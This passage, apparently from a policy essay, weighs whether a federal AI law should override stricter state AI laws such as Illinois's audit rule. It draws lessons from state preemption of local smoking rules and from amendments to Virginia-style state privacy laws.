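Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it requires equally rigorous audits. Without that condition, a developer could follow federal rules on safety frameworks and incident reports but avoid audits, the one major duty in Illinois's law that California's lacks. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audits might meet the condition. If Congress passed the act in March 2027, large developers would need their first audit by March 2028, around the time the Illinois requirement begins.

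These clauses give companies a reason to support a strong federal law, because only a strong law could replace several sets of state paperwork with a single set. A ceiling would give them a reason to support a weak law instead, since even that would free them from the state rules.

### OpenAI's plan for Congress

In a federal blueprint published in June 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to build on the state laws and then override them. Companies could still use much of their existing compliance work, and people in states without a frontier law would gain the same protections. The proposal is a much larger concession than the 2025 moratorium, which offered nothing in return.

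But under this plan, the rules that states adopt first could determine how strict the federal ceiling is. If Massachusetts requires outside evaluations every 120 days and Congress then models the national standard on the strictest state rules, that standard might include those evaluations. If Massachusetts instead copies Illinois, Congress would have no state example of them to build on. A company that expects a federal ceiling therefore has an extra reason to keep state rules mild before Congress acts, and campaigners for stricter rules have an extra reason to get them passed by then.

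OpenAI asked Massachusetts legislators to consider an audit like the one in Illinois. The request is consistent with that incentive, but a simpler explanation is that OpenAI thinks the evaluations would be costly and slow. The three areas in the FRONTIER Act's override match the three elements that OpenAI asked states to agree on in July, but the Illinois law already contained all three, so the match doesn't show that OpenAI shaped the bill.

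### Privacy laws raise the same problem

Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* compares the argument over AI to Congress's unresolved, years-long argument over whether a federal privacy law should override stricter state ones. In 2022 a House committee approved a privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the bill never reached the House floor, partly because California's leaders feared that it would weaken their state's law. The dispute returned with the SECURE Data Act, the House bill on which EPIC testified.

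Virginia's privacy law is a useful example because most state privacy laws follow its template. A federal law that copied it and barred stricter state rules could weaken the 14 state laws that EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund graded above Virginia's. It could override California's requirement that companies obey a browser's opt-out signal and Maryland's limits on data collection.

The same federal law would still help many people. Three of the graded laws scored lower than Virginia's, and 26 states had no comprehensive privacy law in 2026. A federal floor would give people in those states the same gains without taking anything from Californians. The main thing a ceiling adds is that companies would no longer have to deal with stricter rules in some states.

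### One national standard or a floor?

Bullock argues for federal AI rules partly because states lack the staff and expertise to supervise complicated audits of companies based elsewhere. Under the Illinois law, developers choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding. A federal agency could license auditors and write rules against conflicts of interest. Bullock also thinks federal rules could require more than California's law, which xAI satisfies with a safety framework he describes as bare-bones.

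Another risk is that federal officials will act without a clear law. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Bullock argues that Congress should set out when the government may impose such restrictions and how a company can object.

Most of these benefits would come from federal rules whether or not they overrode state law. A licensed auditor could work just as well under a federal minimum that states could exceed. Overriding state law adds uniformity, and it may also be necessary to pass any federal law. Obernolte had long wanted to override state AI laws, and he accepted substantial duties for developers in the compromise with Trahan.

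The argument for floors is that AI is changing quickly. States may respond to dangers that Congress did not foresee, and they have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has. For this reason, Bullock considered the June draft harmful on balance, though he called its safety provisions the best yet proposed at the federal level. He would accept a bill that overrode only the state laws for which Congress had supplied a real substitute.

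An expiry date offers another compromise. The June draft would have blocked a broad range of state laws for three years, while the FRONTIER Act would block a narrower range indefinitely. A company planning its next model might prefer the FRONTIER Act because the rules would be more predictable. A state worried about new dangers might prefer the June draft if it could wait three years, though that is a long time in AI development.

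The Clean Air Act suggests a third option. The Center for American Progress cites it as a model because it sets a baseline that states can exceed. For new cars, however, the act generally bars states from setting their own emission standards. California can seek a federal waiver to set stricter ones, which other states can then copy, so carmakers face at most two sets of standards instead of fifty. An AI law could let one or two states go further on similar terms, but only if federal officials were willing to grant the waivers.

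## Do weak first laws keep stronger ones out?

Congress has not yet limited how strict state AI laws can be, so nobody knows how long such a limit would last. The longest record of a similar arrangement comes from smoking laws. Starting in 1985, many states passed mild smoking laws that overrode stricter city rules, usually at the urging of tobacco companies, and health officials have tracked these laws for decades. State privacy laws show what happens to mild laws when an override matters less. Some, including Utah's and Texas's, override city rules, but cities have rarely tried to regulate consumer privacy.

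### Why tobacco companies wanted state laws

Cities often restricted smoking earlier and more strictly than states did. In 1986 Raymond Pritchard of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote that the industry had a reasonably good record of defeating state restrictions but a worse one against local measures. Four years later Walker Merryman of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, said that the country had 95,000 local governments and the industry had limited resources. Both statements appear in *The Tobacco Industry on Why it Needs Preemption* (2017), by Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, which campaigns against smoking in public places. The group chose the quotations to make its case, but they come from the industry's executives, lobbyists and files.

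A state law could block stricter local rules throughout the state. Suppose a city wants to ban smoking in restaurants, but the state requires only a non-smoking section. If the state law also forbids cities from going further, the city can't impose its ban. In the bargaining model of why companies accept regulation, companies lose less by accepting a law like this because it reduces campaigners' chance of winning stricter rules.

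Internal documents show that Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette maker, wanted state laws that blocked stricter local ones. Tina Walls, an employee, wrote in 1994 that the company did not mind how the pre-emption clauses were worded but was "dead serious about achieving pre-emption in all 50 states". SourceWatch's *Preemptive legislation* quotes a 1995 speech in which her colleague Steven Parrish said the company had already achieved this in 17 states. In a memo on California, Merlo (1994) proposed suing San Francisco, creating a "flurry of legislative activity" and putting an initiative on the ballot. Voters rejected the initiative, Proposition 188, that November.

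Philip Morris also expected that it would need to defend the laws it won. A 1995 document on its work with the hospitality industry lists the goal of fending off attempts to remove overrides or tighten statewide rules. The company probably would not have needed this plan if weak laws reliably ended demand for strict ones.

### How long did the overrides last?

The U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts the states that forbid stricter local tobacco rules. The figures below come from its *State Preemption of Local Tobacco Control Policies*.

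| Local rules that the state overrides | States at the end of 2000 | States at the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking in workplaces and public places | 18 | 12 |
| Tobacco advertising | 18 | 18 |
| Young people's access to tobacco | 21 | 22 |
| At least one of the three | 28 | 27 |
| All three | 11 | 7 |

The number of states overriding local smoking rules reached 19 at the end of 2004 and fell to 12 within five years, according to CDC's *State Preemption of Local Smoke-Free Laws*.

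In 2002 Delaware's legislature became the first to repeal a state law overriding local smoking rules, 17 years after the first state had adopted one. Seven more legislatures repealed theirs, at least in part, between 2005 and 2009. Nevada's voters removed one through a ballot measure, and South Carolina's supreme court ruled that state law did not override local smoking rules. In Washington and New Hampshire, courts ruled that ambiguous state laws did override local rules.

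Other overrides have lasted much longer. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (2025) lists 11 states that overrode local smoke-free workplace rules for the whole period from 1999 to 2021. The CDC classified two of them differently, finding no override in California and dating Washington's to a 2005 court ruling. In the other nine states, the override lasted at least 22 years, although some of those states narrowed it. Overrides in Montana and Rhode Island ended within about four years because legislators had given them expiry dates.

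Overrides on advertising and young people's access hardly changed. CDC attributes this to a decline in local interest in those two subjects by the time campaigners learned they could get overrides repealed. Many laws from the 1990s covered all three subjects, so cities regained power over smoking but not the other two.

Many localities passed smoke-free workplace laws after their states repealed overrides of such laws. In Louisiana, none did before the repeal and 21 did afterwards, while in Illinois the number was two before and 27 afterwards. Across 18 states that had a workplace override at some point, the override was associated with about 0.37 fewer localities passing such laws per state each year, or roughly one fewer every three years.

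This difference may not be entirely due to the overrides. Attitudes to smoking were changing, and legislators may have repealed overrides where cities were most eager to act. But the figure may also be too low, because companies sought overrides in response to local activity. Without the overrides, these states might have had more local laws than average.

Some cities also passed rules on smoking in parks or on e-cigarettes, which the state's override did not cover. California's 1994 workplace smoking law left 16 loopholes, such as one for outdoor dining areas, and the localities in one study closed an average of six.

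A state legislature could still pass a stricter law itself when an override was in place. Six of the seven legislatures that repealed overrides between 2005 and 2009 did so while passing statewide smoking restrictions. But of the 12 states that still had an override at the end of 2009, only Utah and Washington had comprehensive smoke-free laws. Legislators who disliked smoking bans may have both kept the override and declined to pass a statewide ban. CDC also suggests that debates over city ordinances attract press coverage and change people's views of smoking, and that an override tends to end those debates. If so, an override can also weaken the political demand for a stricter state law.

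### When did city laws help state laws pass?

Shipan and Volden (2006), in *Bottom-Up Federalism*, tested whether city smoking laws made state laws more likely. They followed all 50 states and 663 cities with more than 50,000 people from 1975 to 2000. The laws restricted smoking in government buildings or restaurants, or the sale of single cigarettes, which are easier for children to buy. For each year, they calculated what share of a state's population lived in cities with a given restriction and estimated how that share affected the odds of the state adopting the same restriction.

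City laws could make a state law more likely to pass, through what Shipan and Volden call a snowball effect. State legislators see that a city's law works and is popular, and restaurants that must obey it want the same rule for competitors in the next town. But city laws could also act as a pressure valve, reducing demand for a state law if the most committed campaigners win at home and lose interest.

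On average, neither effect prevailed. The result turned mainly on how professional the state legislature was, measured by an index of pay, staff and session length. In their main estimate, the effect of city coverage on the log-odds of a state law was:

effect = −4.54 + 14.03 × professionalism

Each extra percentage point of the population covered by city laws lowered the odds of a state law by about 4 percent in a legislature that scored 0, and raised them by about 2.5 percent in one that scored 0.5, like Michigan's. The effect was zero at a score of about 0.32. The pressure-valve effect was stronger in just over half of the states, and the two effects roughly balanced in another third.

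The pattern was similar for legislators' pay alone. The table shows the estimated chance that a state would restrict smoking in restaurants in a given year.

| Legislators' yearly pay, in 2000 dollars | No residents covered by city laws | Half of residents covered |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4% | Near zero |
| $35,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $70,000 | Under 2% | Over 16% |

Strong health groups also seemed to help city laws lead to state laws, but the evidence was clear only for laws on single cigarettes. Where these groups were weak, extending city laws to another 10 percent of the state's population lowered the odds of a state law by 56 percent. The same increase raised the odds by about 16 percent where health groups were among the state's ten most influential lobbies.

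Shipan and Volden's explanation is that well-paid legislators with enough staff have more time and ambition to learn from cities. They controlled for ideology, smoking rates and the tobacco lobby, but states with professional legislatures may also differ in unmeasured ways. They left overrides for later work because too few states had them, though excluding those states did not change the results. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), they later found that coercion by state governments was one of four influences on the smoking policies of 675 cities.

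The 2006 study looked at city laws, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of a state's own weak law. A city law protects nobody outside the city, so part of the demand for a state law remains. A weak state law gives everyone a little protection, which might reduce that demand more. All restaurants in the state also face the same rule, so they have no reason to demand stricter rules for their competitors across town.

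The study also counted any restriction on smoking in restaurants, from a required non-smoking section to a complete ban, and dropped a state from the analysis once it adopted one. A state that required non-smoking sections in 1980 and banned smoking in 1995 would count only as having acted in 1980, so the method cannot show whether the first law delayed the second.

It suggests that a weak law is most likely to keep out a stricter one where campaign groups are weak and legislators have little time or staff.

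### What happened to mild privacy laws?

Privacy law is a more direct test, because several states passed a mild law modeled on Virginia's and later took up the issue again. The table covers changes through 2025.

| State and year of law | Later changes | Overall direction | Right to cure | General right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2021 | Narrower right to delete data (2022), rules on young children's data (2024), time limits on social media for under-16s (2025) | Weakened, then strengthened | 30 days, with no expiry date | None |
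| Connecticut, 2022 | Rules on health data and minors (2023), wider coverage and more types of sensitive data (2025) | Strengthened | 60 days until the end of 2024, then at the attorney general's discretion | None |
| Montana, 2023 | Wider coverage and rules on minors (2025) | Strengthened | 60 days, repealed in 2025 | None |
| Oregon, 2023 | Ban on selling precise location data and data about under-16s (2025) | Strengthened | 30 days until January 2026 | None |

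All four states strengthened their laws within about three years. Virginia's legislators first weakened theirs in 2022, before it took effect. They let a company that had obtained someone's data from another source opt the person out of most uses instead of deleting the data.

Some changes were substantial. Connecticut's law originally applied to most companies only if they handled the data of at least 100,000 people. A 2025 amendment lowered that to 35,000 from July 2026 and removed the threshold for companies that sell personal data. In Montana, Daniel Zolnikov, who had sponsored the law, got its temporary cure period repealed early. He did so in a part-time legislature with few staff, the kind in which Shipan and Volden's results would suggest that a first law reduces pressure for further legislation.

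The cure periods in Connecticut and Oregon ended without a new vote because the original laws had set expiry dates for them. Virginia's law did not set one for its cure period. As with the smoking overrides in Montana and Rhode Island, campaigners did not need to find a majority for repeal where there was an expiry date.

These four states are not representative. Connecticut, Montana and Oregon started with laws that privacy groups graded above Virginia's. Iowa, Tennessee and Indiana passed some of the lowest-graded laws. Those laws took effect only in 2025 or 2026, so legislators there have had less time to see how they work.

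Legislators in Connecticut, Montana and Oregon made their privacy laws stricter in 2025, which is evidence of resistance to the industry. Zeng and colleagues cite the lack of new industry-written laws that year, but this is weaker evidence because no state passed a new comprehensive privacy law of any kind.

Legislators strengthened these privacy laws much sooner than most states repealed their smoking overrides. One reason may be that they could add a rule on location data without reopening the rest of the law. An override is harder to repeal in small steps, and repealing it gives power to cities whose choices legislators may dislike. Privacy and smoking also differ in many other ways, including how much money companies stood to lose. Even with the amendments, the mild privacy laws may still have kept stricter ones out, since a state without a mild law might have passed a much stricter one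 by 2025, or nothing at all.

### Stricter laws in Washington and Maryland

Washington never passed a comprehensive privacy law. In 2023 it instead passed the My Health My Data Act, which covers fewer kinds of data but has stricter rules. A company needs consent to collect health data beyond what a requested service requires, and signed permission to sell any health data. Health data includes location records that suggest someone has visited a clinic. People can use the state's consumer protection law to sue over violations of the act.

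Washington might have passed a weaker health-data law if it had already had a Virginia-style privacy law to amend. Connecticut had one, and its 2023 health-data rules left enforcement to the attorney general. But Nevada, which had no comprehensive privacy law, passed a health-data law that year that did not let people sue either. Washington's weak 2017 biometric law also did not prevent the state from passing its stricter health-data law.

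Maryland's comprehensive 2024 privacy law lets companies collect only data that is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide or maintain a product or service the customer requested, Color of Change reports. A weather app could not record its users' reading habits merely because its privacy notice listed advertising as a purpose, which Virginia's law would allow. The app could use a person's precise location to provide a forecast but could not sell that location, because Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data.

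Connecticut's 2025 amendment borrowed the words "reasonably necessary and proportionate" but applied them to the purposes a company discloses, so a company can still justify more collection by listing more purposes. Maryland had no comprehensive law to amend, so its legislators did not have to persuade companies to give up terms they had already won. But most states that started without a law passed something closer to Virginia's, so Maryland's example does not show that starting without one usually produces a stricter law.

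### The right to sue

Amendments to state privacy laws widened definitions, covered more companies and ended cure periods, but none of the four states in the table added a general right to sue. Weak first laws were probably not the main obstacle, because attempts to include a right to sue also failed in states without a comprehensive privacy law, such as Maine, where a bill died in 2024.

Vermont came closer. In 2024 its legislature passed a privacy bill, H.121, that would have let people sue large companies over some violations. Governor Phil Scott vetoed it in June, partly because he thought the right to sue would make Vermont an outlier and a riskier place to do business. The House voted 128 to 17 to override the veto, but the override failed in the Senate, 14 to 15.

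Vermont had no mild privacy law of its own that could have satisfied demand. But in his veto message, Scott recommended that the state adopt Connecticut's law instead and noted that New Hampshire had largely done so. Shipan and Volden assume that a law in one state cannot reduce pressure for a law in another. Scott's veto suggests that a mild law can still help a governor in another state reject a stricter bill, by providing an alternative that neighbouring states already use. He objected to the right to sue for other reasons too, so he might have vetoed the bill even if Connecticut had never passed its law.
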